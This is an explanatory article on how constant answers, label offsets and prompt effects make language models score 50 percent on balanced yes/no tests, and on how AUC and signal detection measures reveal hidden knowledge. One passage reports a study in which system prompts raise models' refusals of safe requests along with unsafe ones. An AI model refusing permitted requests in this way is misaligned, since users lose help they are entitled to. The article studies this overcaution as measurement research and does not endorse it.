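# Constant answers in yes/no tests of language models: why they score exactly 50 percent on balanced data, what causes them and how they are caught

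## How a yes/no test is scored and why a constant answer gets half marks

A language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for each word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT produce their replies by repeating that step. Researchers use tests to measure what these models can do, and many of the tests allow only two answers, such as Yes and No or True and False. Each allowed answer is called a *label*, and a test is *label-balanced* when each label is correct for half of the questions.

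Sometimes a model gives the same label to every question. This is called a *constant answer*, and it scores exactly 50 percent on a label-balanced test because each label is correct for half the questions. Flipping a coin also scores 50 percent on average, so the score alone can't distinguish the two cases. They can be very different, because a model that always gives one label may still contain the information needed to answer many of the questions correctly.

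Word-in-Context (*WiC*; Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) is a typical two-label test, built from usage examples in dictionaries and similar resources. Each question gives two sentences that share a word, and the test-taker decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. The correct label for "Justify the margins" and "The end justifies the means" is False, because the first uses "justify" in its typesetting sense. The test set has 1,400 pairs, half True and half False. People who labelled samples of 100 pairs got about 80 percent right.

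### Reading the answer

Testers usually get a label from a model in one of two ways. One is to compare probabilities. The tester gives the model the question followed by the word "Answer:", looks up the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, and records the more probable one. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes this procedure for Word-in-Context. If "yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "no" has 0.02, the tester records Yes, even though the model put 95 percent of its probability on other continuations. The method therefore always produces a label, even when the model could not understand the question.

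The alternative is to let the model write a reply and have a program search it for a label. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) does this in a grammar test covering 30 languages. The prompt asks whether a sentence has any grammar or spelling issues and requires a one-word answer, Yes or No. A program removes stray spaces, converts the reply to lower case and checks whether it begins with "yes" or "no". For the fewer than 2 percent of replies that fail this check, a second language model reads only the reply and decides which label it means. The few replies that this model cannot classify either, all of them empty, count as wrong whichever label was correct. This rule is sensible because it gives a model that returns nothing a score of zero. A program that counted every blank as No would give the same model half marks, which is one of several software faults discussed in a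 later section.

### Where the 50 percent comes from

Once every question has a recorded label, the results fit in a table with four cells.

| | Model gives Yes | Model gives No |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer is Yes** | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
| **Correct answer is No** | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of Yes-questions the model gets right: TP / (TP + FN). The *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of No-questions it gets right: TN / (TN + FP). Many papers call these recall and specificity. Together they are the model's *per-label accuracy*.

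Ordinary accuracy is a weighted average of the two. Suppose a test has N questions and Yes is correct for a share p of them. There are then pN Yes-questions, of which the model gets TPR × pN right, and (1 − p)N No-questions, of which it gets TNR × (1 − p)N right. Adding these and dividing by N gives

accuracy = p·TPR + (1 − p)·TNR

A model that always answers Yes has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so its accuracy is p, the share of questions whose correct answer is Yes. A model that always answers No has the rates reversed and scores 1 − p. When p is 0.5, both score exactly 0.5.

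On a test with 500 questions whose correct answer is Yes and 500 whose correct answer is No, a model that always answers Yes gets the first 500 right and the rest wrong, so it scores 50 percent. A model that always answers No also scores 50 percent. If the test instead has 620 Yes-questions and 380 No-questions, always answering Yes scores 62 percent and always answering No scores 38 percent, while random guessing still averages 50 percent. The constant Yes is then 12 points above chance, although it reflects no more knowledge than before.

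Test makers balance their labels to remove this advantage. A system that ignores the question and answers Yes with a fixed probability q has a TPR of q and a TNR of 1 − q, so its expected accuracy is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). With p at 0.62, this comes to 0.38 + 0.24q, which rises with q, so such a system does best by always answering Yes. With p at 0.5, the expected accuracy is 0.5 whatever q is, so always answering Yes is no better than guessing at random.

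On an unbalanced test, a model can score above 50 percent by always giving the more common answer. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, compressed a small language model so that most of its weights could take only three values, then tested it on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The compressed model gave the same answer to every question and scored 62.7 percent, exactly the share of the more common label. The original model also scored 62.7 percent, so someone who compared only the scores would conclude that compression had preserved all of the model's reading ability. The same thing happened on a paraphrase test (69.7 percent) and a grammar test (65.7 percent).

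A model that gives nearly the same answer every time can score well above 50 percent on an unbalanced test. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a test of whether images are real or fake, 79 percent of the images are fake. GLM 5.2 scored 71.0 percent even though it called all 21 real images fake, which made its true negative rate (TNR) zero. It also missed some of the fakes, so it scored lower than the 79 percent a system would get by answering "fake" every time.

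A test set can also become unbalanced by accident. In *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched photographs of normal and defective power-line parts one to one, then split them into training and test sets, keeping related pictures in the same set. The defective pictures were more clustered, and the test set ended up with 1,255 normal items and 766 defective ones. A model that always answered "normal" would score 62.1 percent on it, so counting the labels in the test set is safer than assuming that a balanced design kept it balanced.

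### Three systems that score 50 percent

On a balanced test, a constant answer scores 50 percent, the same as a coin flip does on average. The grammar test of Burkert and colleagues has 50 sentences with errors and 50 without in each language, and they note that any model which "always returns the same answer, regardless of the sentence, scores exactly 50% accuracy". *M-ArtAgent* (2026), a paper on detecting influence in art, calculates that always answering Yes on its own balanced test gives a true positive rate of 100 percent, a true negative rate of 0 and an average of 50 percent.

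On a label-balanced test, p is 0.5 and the accuracy formula reduces to (TPR + TNR) / 2, the average of the two rates. A score of 50 percent means only that the rates add up to 1. They could be 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 0.3 and 0.7. Zhang and colleagues prove a more general result, which also allows for refusals to answer. They show that models with the same average can make opposite kinds of error, and that no calculation from the average alone can tell those models apart.

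At least three quite different systems can therefore stand behind the same half marks. Here is how each would do on 1,000 balanced questions.

| System | Yes-questions right (of 500) | No-questions right (of 500) | On a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | about 250 | about 250 | a different set of questions right |
| Always gives Yes | 500 | 0 | the same set right |
| Knows half the answers, firmly wrong on the rest | 250 | 250 | the same set right |

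Per-label accuracy immediately identifies a constant answer, but it can't distinguish a random guesser from a model that consistently gets the same half of the questions right, if that model's errors fall equally on both labels. Repeating the test can distinguish them, and so can sorting the questions by subject, since consistent mistakes tend to cluster in particular subjects. The exact score also helps identify a constant answer, which always gets exactly 500 of 1,000 balanced questions right, while a random guesser typically strays from 50 percent by a point or two and gets exactly 500 right only about one time in 40.

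The grammar test comes close to producing the partly informed model. Burkert and colleagues had linguists write sentences to trick language models, kept only those that fooled at least two of five models, and then chose the hardest for each language. Of the 53 models they tested, 29 scored at or below chance. The average TPR was 0.44 and the average TNR 0.54, so these were not constant answers. The models also knew some grammar. GPT-5.5 scored 0.18 on the selected sentences, using the Matthews coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but 0.90 on sentences the linguists had written that were not selected for difficulty. The low scores came largely from the choice of questions. Qwen 3-235B scored −0.34 on the selected sentences, well below what guessing or a constant answer would be likely to produce over so many questions.

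A score below 50 percent on a small sample may be due to chance. *ChaosBench-Logic v2* (Thomas, 2026) tested models on whether physical and mathematical systems behave chaotically. On 68 questions about behaviour at particular settings, LLaMA 3.3-70B correctly answered 9 of the 31 questions whose answer was True and 20 of the 37 whose answer was False. Thomas takes this as a sign that the model has learned rules that are reliably wrong. That may be right, but 29 correct answers out of 68 is weak evidence for it, since random guessing would score that low or lower about one time in seven.

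Many models lean toward one answer without giving it every time. The *label rate*, the share of questions on which a model gives a stated label, measures this lean. On the full set of 40,886 questions that Thomas used, True was correct 49.5 percent of the time, but the smaller LLaMA 3.1-8B had a True rate of only 21.6 percent. Its TPR was 0.32 and its TNR 0.88, so the formula gives 0.495 × 0.32 + 0.505 × 0.88, or about 0.60, which matches the reported accuracy of 60.2 percent. Answering False every time would score only 50.5 percent on this set, so the lean by itself gained the model almost nothing, and Thomas's objection that the model inflated its accuracy by defaulting to False cannot be quite right. A better objection is that the accuracy figure does not show that the model missed two-thirds of the True questions.

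### GPT-3 and Word-in-Context

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, contains a well-known example of a score near 50 percent. GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent on the Word-in-Context test in the "few-shot" setting, with 32 solved examples in the prompt before the real question. The researchers described this as "at random chance". They tried several other wordings, but none did well. They suspected that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two pieces of text, because it also scored low on similar tasks.

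That may be so, but accuracy alone does not show how GPT-3 got its score. On 1,400 balanced pairs, 49.4 percent is about 692 right. Random guessing would often land that close to 700. Giving the same answer every time would score exactly 700, so GPT-3 must have varied its answers, but it may have done so very rarely. A model that answered No to all but 20 pairs, and was right on 6 of those 20, would also get 692. So could a model that understood some words well and consistently misjudged others. GPT-3's TPR and TNR would have shown whether it gave nearly the same answer throughout.

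*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* also lists a score of 0.00 percent for GPT-3 on this test, with no solved examples in the prompt. Neither guessing nor a constant label gives zero on a balanced test. A model would have to get every pair wrong, which takes as much knowledge as getting every pair right, so it is more likely that the scorer failed to match the replies to either label.

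Newer models do much better on this kind of question, and researchers now sometimes publish the figures for each label. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new version of the test with 2,798 pairs, half of them True. It uses broader distinctions between meanings than the original, so its scores are not directly comparable with GPT-3's. Six open models averaged 74.9 percent when they answered without first explaining their reasoning. They got 94.0 percent of the False pairs right but only 55.8 percent of the True pairs, and answered False 69.1 percent of the time. A model may favor one answer for reasons other than habit. When people reviewed 120 errors from runs in which the models explained their reasoning, they agreed with the model in 39 cases, and in 32 they found that it had drawn a finer distinction between meanings than the human labels did.

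## How a fixed preference for one label can hide what a model knows

When a model answers True to every statement, its labels can't show whether it knows anything, but the probabilities behind them sometimes can.

Those probabilities combine into one number, the *label log-odds*, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of True divided by the probability of False. It is 0 when the two labels are equally probable, positive when True is more probable and negative when False is. At +2, True is about seven times as probable as False. A simple model splits the number into two parts:

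label log-odds for statement x = e(x) + b

Here e(x) is the *evidence*, which depends on the statement, and b is the *label offset*, which is the same for every statement. The model answers True when e(x) + b is positive. The offset can come from the label words, the example answers in the prompt or the wording of the question.

Suppose a test has three true statements and three false ones, and the offset is +2.5.

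| Correct answer | Evidence e(x) | Log-odds e(x) + 2.5 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | +2.0 | +4.5 | True |
| True | +1.2 | +3.7 | True |
| True | +0.6 | +3.1 | True |
| False | −0.5 | +2.0 | True |
| False | −1.1 | +1.4 | True |
| False | −1.9 | +0.6 | True |

All six sums are positive, so the model answers True six times and scores 50 percent. But every true statement has higher log-odds than every false one, so the log-odds separate the true statements from the false ones perfectly.

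The model gives the same answer every time once the offset exceeds the strongest evidence against the favored label, which is 1.9 here. With an offset of 1.5, it would correctly reject the last statement and score four out of six. With an offset between −0.6 and +0.5, it would answer all six correctly. Below −2.0, it would always answer False and score 50 percent again.

An offset of 2.5 outweighs evidence that runs from −1.9 to +2.0, but it would hardly matter if the evidence ran from −20 to +20. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits a similar formula to language models that judge which of two answers is better. The formula gives each judge an offset, like b, for its fixed tendency toward the first answer, and a multiplier for how strongly it responds to the difference between the answers. When the multiplier is small, even a small offset can make the judge pick the answer in the same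 position every time.

### Measuring the ranking

The usual measure of a ranking is the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of true statements called True (the true positive rate) against the share of false statements called True, as the cut-off for answering True is lowered. The AUC is also the average number of points over all pairs of one true and one false statement, where a pair gets 1 point if the true statement has the higher score, half a point for a tie and 0 otherwise. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) gives this definition for confidence scores. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, a random one has 0.5 on average, and a perfectly reversed one has 0.

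The six statements make nine pairs of one true and one false statement. The true statement scores higher in all nine, so the AUC is 1. The offset doesn't change the AUC, because adding 2.5 to both scores in a pair doesn't change which is higher.

AUC only helps if the tester keeps the log-odds. If the tester recorded only the labels, all nine pairs are ties and the AUC is 0.5. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that the AUC of a bare Yes/No verdict always equals the average of the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR), which is also the accuracy on a label-balanced test. A pair earns one point if both items get the right label, which happens in a share TPR × TNR of pairs, and half a point if both items get the same label. The average score per pair is the AUC, and it simplifies to (TPR + TNR) / 2.

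A model's yes/no verdicts can lose much of the information in its probabilities. When Qwen2.5 judged answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its verdicts had an AUC of 0.582, while the probability it gave to Yes had an AUC of 0.873. This was the widest gap among six combinations of model and problem set, and the narrowest was about 0.15.

### A model that answered Yes 1,200 times

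Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe a real model that behaves much like the six-statement example. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small 0.6-billion-parameter model, a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It followed in 600 questions but not in the other 600, where they had changed the meaning of the correct conclusion with one edit, usually by adding or removing a negation. The model answered Yes to all 1,200 and scored exactly 50 percent.

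The model's log-odds had an AUC of 0.887, so the valid conclusion ranked above the invalid one in about 89 percent of pairs. But the average log-odds was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and none of the 1,200 values was negative. The cut-off that best separated valid from invalid conclusions was about 2.9, where Yes is roughly 19 times as probable as No.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. One such probe reached an AUC of 0.964 on types of argument that were not in its training data. Most of the information therefore reached the output probabilities and was lost only when the model picked a label.

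Not all of this information should be called logical ability. A probe still reached 0.817 without the premises in the prompt, presumably because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible by themselves. When the edit only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the probe reached 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is better evidence that the model used the premises.

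If an offset causes the failure, accuracy should fall as the offset grows, even when the ranking stays good. Villuri and colleagues tested this on five models, using 90 combinations of model, question wording, label words and option order. Accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93, while the AUC varied much less. Accuracy was near 50 percent once the average log-odds was more than about two standard deviations from zero.

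A constant answer can also hide very little knowledge. The same small model answered Yes to every question in a second task, which described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a stated position. On the longer paths, the AUC was only 0.54 for the log-odds and 0.58 for the probe, so the model had barely worked out the answers. When arbitrary letters replaced Yes and No, the 4-billion-parameter version had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, so it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. Subtracting an offset, which a later section covers, can't fix that. These tests used artificial English puzzles and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how often constant answers hide knowledge in large current models.

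### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists faced the same problem long before language models existed. A person listening for a faint tone can report more of the tones by hearing better or by saying yes more readily. *Signal detection theory* separates these two causes. It assumes that each trial produces evidence, which is higher on average when a signal is present, and that the observer says yes when the evidence passes a cut-off. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence with a signal and the average without one, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages.

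In a True/False test, the true statements are the signals. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of true statements that the model calls True, which is the same as the true positive rate. The *false-alarm rate*, FA, is the share of false statements that it calls True, or 1 minus the true negative rate. If the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of statement, then

H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and FA = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

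where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses these two equations for a human memory test. The function z reverses Φ, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Applying z to both equations and then subtracting or adding them gives the standard formulas:

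d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

A negative c means the model leans toward True. A larger offset toward True lowers c, and if the evidence is centered on zero, c is −b divided by the standard deviation of the evidence. The table shows what happens on a label-balanced test when the criterion changes and d′ stays at 2.

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
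| 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| −1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% |
| −2 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 57.9% |
| −3 | 99.997% | 97.7% | 51.1% |

Under these assumptions the AUC equals Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.92 in all four rows. Accuracy drops from 84 percent to almost 50 percent, while the model's ability to tell the statements apart stays the same.

The formulas don't work when a model always gives the same answer. If it always answers True, H and FA are both 1, z(1) is infinite, and infinity minus infinity has no value. A model with a d′ of 0 and a model with a d′ of 2 will both answer True every time if the criterion is low enough, so their labels can't be used to tell them apart.

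Researchers often avoid the infinities with the *log-linear correction*, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of true statements before dividing, and does the same with false alarms and false statements. With 500 true and 500 false statements, a model that always answers True then gets H and FA of 0.999, a d′ of 0 and a c of −3.09. That zero comes from the correction and isn't evidence that the model lacks knowledge. When the groups differ in size, a constant answer doesn't even give zero. For example, with 600 signals and 250 non-signals, d′ is about 0.26 for always saying yes and −0.26 for always saying no.

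It is better to calculate sensitivity from the log-odds when they are available. Laubrock (2026) does this in *Represented but misread* by computing the AUC and converting it to d′ as √2 × z(AUC). This works even when the model gives the same label every time.

### What moves the criterion

According to signal detection theory, telling an observer that signals are common should change the criterion but not sensitivity. Laubrock tested this prediction on six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each came in two versions, a *base model* trained only to predict text and a *post-trained* model trained further to act as an assistant. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and the prompt gave the share of AI-written texts in the study as either 20 or 80 percent.

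Raising the stated share moved the criterion toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same label at both shares, so the measured criterion could not move. Across all 72, the criterion (c) changed by 1.19 on average, while sensitivity (d′) changed by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. The fairest test comes from the 14 comparisons in which the answers varied enough under both prompts. The criterion moved reliably in all 14 of these, and sensitivity in 3.

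The log-odds show how much weight the models gave to the stated share of AI-written texts. Raising that share from 20 to 80 percent multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by 16, so an ideal reasoner would add the natural logarithm of 16, or 2.77, to its log-odds for every text. The base models added only 0.18 to 1.40, and each added nearly the same amount for every text, as an offset would. Five of the six post-trained models added between 3.67 and 10.93, and the amount differed considerably from text to text, so the stated share did more than shift an offset in those models.

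Researchers can study a chatbot's refusals in the same way. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) treats unsafe requests as signals and refusals as yes answers. The study tested 13 models on the same requests under 72 system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing harmful requests, with vague, explicit and very explicit versions of each.

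The criterion averaged 0.553 under prompts that favored answering and 0.302 under prompts that favored refusing, and it was lower under the latter in every model. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average, this drop would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74 to 82 percent and refusals of safe ones from about 4 to 7 percent. The criterion also fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for the most explicit ones, while d′ barely changed (2.36 and 2.41). If a model refuses more dangerous requests after its system prompt is rewritten, it may therefore just be refusing more of everything, which developers can check by also measuring refusals of safe requests.

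The type of prompt affected sensitivity somewhat. Average d′ was as high as 2.46 under the answering prompts and 2.25 under prompts that told the model to rely on evidence. The exact figures call for caution because a language model sorted the replies into refusals and other responses, and a human checker agreed with it on only 72 of 105 replies. The three most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, also answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt, compared with 850 for the ten open models.

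Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, show why the distinction matters for AI agents, which must decide whether to act. On a test of when to use a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it on most questions, including many where it should not have. Balanced accuracy doesn't show that the first model needs to act more often and the second less often.

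The researchers then moved the criterion directly by altering the internal activations of four models so that they acted more readily. They trained an ordinary copy of each model to imitate the altered one. On five outside tests, the AUC stayed within 0.02 of its original value. Accuracy generally rose where a model had acted too rarely and tended to fall where it had already acted too often, in one case by about ten points.

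A measured criterion can combine two biases. A model that rarely answers Yes to "Is using the tool a wise choice?" may be biased against using the tool or toward the word No. Dong and colleagues separated the two by also asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that No meant using it. Of 16 models, four were mainly biased toward the word No. The other twelve were still biased against using the tool after the researchers removed the word bias from the estimate.

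### How training changes the use of what a model represents

An offset can't explain every gap between a model's answers and the information inside it. In Laubrock's authorship task, linear probes separated human from AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own log-odds did far worse and often had a negative d′. The post-trained Qwen3-8B scored −1.01 on newspaper articles, so it tended to rate human articles as more likely to be AI-written than AI articles were. An offset shifts all the log-odds equally and can't reverse their order. The model must have used misleading features of the texts, or treated reliable signs of one source as signs of the other.

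Post-training lowered sensitivity in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version, with a mean change in d′ of −0.34. The size of the drop in each comparison depended a good deal on the prompt's wording.

On another task, post-training helped a great deal. Laubrock asked the models whether negated statements were true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, answered False almost every time, although probes could separate the true statements from the false ones perfectly. The d′ of their log-odds was 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. After the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, these values rose to 3.36 and 4.54, the latter being the highest the test could register. The two base models gave almost identical labels, but subtracting an offset from the log-odds would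 have helped OLMo 2 somewhat and left Apertus below chance.

The tasks probably differ because the training data contained thousands of true-or-false questions but, as far as Laubrock could find, none about whether a text was AI-written. To test the effect of such examples, Laubrock trained OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts. The model's d′ on a separate set of newspaper articles reached 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the added labels were random. On chat messages, its d′ fell to −0.58 because the features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chat. Probes could still identify the AI-written chat messages about as well as before, so the training had mostly changed how the model used its information.

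*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a case where post-training seems to have changed mainly the criterion. The base and post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B answered the same trivia questions, and the study measured how well the probability a model gave its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones. Sensitivity differed by only 0.055 between the versions, while the criterion differed by 0.48. However, the AUC was 0.84 for the base model and 0.77 for the post-trained one, which fits this reading less well.

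### Where the theory fits only approximately

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence is equally spread out for signals and non-signals. A common check is to plot z(H) against z(FA) at many cut-offs. Under the theory, the points form a straight line, and its slope is the spread for non-signals divided by the spread for signals. Equal spreads give a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes between 0.54 and 0.84 at the standard sampling setting, so the evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones.

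Unequal spreads can make a pure change of criterion look like a change in sensitivity. Suppose the line is z(H) = 1 + 0.6 × z(FA). At a false-alarm rate of 16 percent, z(FA) is about −1 and z(H) about 0.4, so d′ comes out at 1.4. At a false-alarm rate of 84 percent, z(FA) is about 1 and z(H) about 1.6, so d′ is only 0.6. The model has the same ability in both cases. Small shifts in d′, like some of those that Gupta and Tanwisuth found between prompts, could partly come from this. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses an alternative index that allows for the slope s:

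d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × the value of z(H) where z(FA) = 0

This equals d′ when the slope is 1. In the example it is about 1.21 at every cut-off. The AUC doesn't assume bell curves, so it is the safer choice when the tester has the log-odds. Cacioli's slopes come from open trivia questions, where the model is scored on an answer it produces itself, so they may not carry over to tests with two fixed labels.

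Some changes that seem likely to affect only the criterion also affect sensitivity. Cacioli varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion as expected, but it also raised the AUC by 0.07 to 0.15. The models had not become more knowledgeable, and the base model's accuracy on one set of trivia questions fell from 59 to 34 percent. A higher temperature changes which answers the model produces, so the AUCs at the two settings are based on different sets of right and wrong answers. Prompts that asked for caution barely moved the criterion but lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25.

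A model's evidence for Yes may also not grow steadily stronger as the case for Yes improves. Dong and colleagues built their questions so that a rule could calculate how much a tool would help, for example by how far a humidifier would bring a dry room back to normal. The models answered Yes more often when a tool helped than when it did harm, but no model reliably answered Yes more often for a very helpful tool than for a slightly helpful one. When a tool overshot and left the situation no better, the models still accepted it about as often as they accepted tools that helped.

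## How label words and example answers in the prompt fix the response

The label offset, a model's fixed lean toward one label, can come from the prompt. Many prompts begin with *in-context examples*, solved questions that show the model what kind of answer to give. A test of whether film reviews are favorable might start with "Subpar acting", labeled Negative, then "Beautiful film", labeled Positive, and end with an unlabeled review. The examples don't change the model's weights, but by reading them the model may learn what the labels mean and may also pick up a preference for one of them.

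### Preferences in GPT-3

In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labeled film reviews and asked it to label others. Changing only the order of the four examples could move accuracy from 54.3 to 93.4 percent. The researchers attributed this swing to three preferences in the model.

GPT-3 favored the *majority label*, the one that appeared most often in the examples. Adding a single example to a prompt that had none often lowered accuracy, because the model kept repeating that example's label. It also favored the most recent label. After three Positive examples and then one Negative, it answered Negative for nearly 90 percent of the reviews, so the last label outweighed the majority. Finally, it favored *common tokens* (words or pieces of words). On a balanced test with 14 topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often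 as "artist", and in general it gave a label more often if the word was common on the web (a correlation of 0.67).

Together these preferences usually acted like a simple offset. With one prompt, GPT-3 called far too many reviews Positive, but raising the probability required for Positive from 0.5 to 0.68 brought its accuracy to 94 percent. That threshold corresponds to log-odds of only about +0.75, so even a small offset can cause many wrong answers.

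A label can also lose because the model splits an answer's probability among synonyms, as *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 rated "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A." In a yes/no test, the probability of a positive answer might be split among "Yes", "yeah" and "correct", while most of the probability of a negative answer goes to "No".

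*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a simple check for whether competition from other wordings could change the answer. It can't if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two labels. If Yes has 0.60 and No has 0.35, only 0.05 is left for other wordings, which is too little to close the gap of 0.25. If Yes has 0.03 and No has 0.02, the other 0.95 could reverse the result.

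The topic of the test can also make a model prefer one label. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to label tweets as hateful or neutral. The model had no preference when they replaced the tweet with random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when they used random words from the test tweets. On tasks where the topic created a strong preference, GPT-J rarely beat random guessing, whichever examples the prompt contained.

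### Lopsided examples in newer models

The majority label still has a strong effect on small models. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples of a simple task, such as deciding whether "barks, fetches sticks" describes a dog or a cat. When all eight examples had the same label, accuracy on questions with the other label fell to 12 percent or less in every model, compared with 51 to 86 percent for balanced examples. A single exception could make a large difference, as with Qwen3-8B, which got 42 percent right when seven examples shared a label and 0 percent when all eight did. A single example with the other label reversed the failure completely when it came last but had no effect when it came first.

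Liu also decoded the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B as if they were its output. The correct answer scored higher than the wrong one on nearly all questions at layers 9 to 11, but on none by layer 14. The model therefore seems to have computed the correct answer and then discarded it. This may be a reasonable response to the prompt, because eight examples that all have the same label could suggest that the label never changes.

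The evidence on milder imbalance is mixed. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on 197 two-label tasks, with eight examples in each prompt. On average, imbalance made little difference unless one or none of the eight examples had the rarer label.

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, found that even a three-to-one imbalance in the example answers had a large effect. They gave Llama-3.1-8B four example verdicts and used it to judge whether answers to questions about videos matched reference answers. With three Yes examples and one No, it accepted 86 and 83 percent of the answers in two sets of 200, although humans accepted only 56.5 and 63.5 percent by consensus. With three No examples and one Yes, it accepted 58 and 64 percent, very close to the human figures.

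Ahmad and colleagues conclude that lopsided examples can inflate this judge's scores but not lower them. They suggest that the judge already has a bias toward Yes, so extra No examples only offset it. Their own results fit this explanation poorly, because with balanced examples the judge's acceptance rate was within 2.5 points of the human rate. They also tried only one set of examples at each level of imbalance, and the Yes-heavy set had a different mix of question types.

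### Twenty pairs of label words

Balancing the examples doesn't always prevent a constant answer. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) define *label collapse* as a failure in which a model gives the same label whatever the query. They tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters each. Llama-3 and Qwen3.5 write one token after another, as most language models do. LLaDA, LLaDA-Instruct (a version of LLaDA trained further for chat) and iLLaDA (which its developers trained separately from scratch) are *diffusion language models*. These start with blanks and fill them in over several passes.

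Each prompt was a list of sentences, either film reviews or statements from a safety test, each followed by "Answer:" and a label. The researchers changed the label words but not the sentences. In one version, favorable reviews were labeled "fast" and unfavorable ones "slow". They tested 20 pairs of label words and up to 30 examples, with 200 queries for each condition.

They also arranged the same examples in four orders. Four examples of each label, P and N, could be alternating (PNPNPNPN), grouped (PPPPNNNN), blocked (PPPNNNPN) or shuffled (such as PNNNPNPP).

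Guo and Yuan measured how often the model gave the first label of the pair and how many answers it got right.

| Grade | Rate of the first label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard collapse | at most 5% or at least 95%, in every condition tested for that model and pair | at most 55% |
| Collapse | at most 20% or at least 80% | at most 60% |
| Drift | at least 15 points from 50% | at least 70% |
| Healthy | less than 15 points from 50% | at least 85% |

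The next table shows how often models gave the first label when the prompt contained eight alternating examples. Bold marks rates at least 0.30 away from 0.5, the study's threshold for collapse in this table. An asterisk means that more than 30 percent of replies matched neither label, which a later section covers.

| Label words | LLaDA | LLaDA-Instruct | iLLaDA | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
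| circle/square | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** |
| positive/negative | **0.89** | **0.90** | 0.50 | **0.91** | **0.88** |
| hot/cold | **0.99** | **1.00** | 0.48 | **0.98** | **0.99** |
| kind/cruel | **1.00** | **1.00** | 0.48 | **0.99** | **1.00** |
| quiet/loud | **1.00** | **1.00** | 0.55 | **1.00** | **0.85** |
| fast/slow | **1.00** | **1.00** | 0.49 | **0.95** | 0.53 |
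| rich/poor | **1.00** | **1.00** | 0.48 | **0.99** | 0.50 |
| ancient/modern | **0.93** | **1.00** | 0.65 | **0.98** | 0.55 |
| safe/unsafe | 0.35 | 0.30 | **0.00** | **0.10** | **0.00** |
| true/false | 0.41 | **0.96** | **0.00** | **0.88** | 0.58 |
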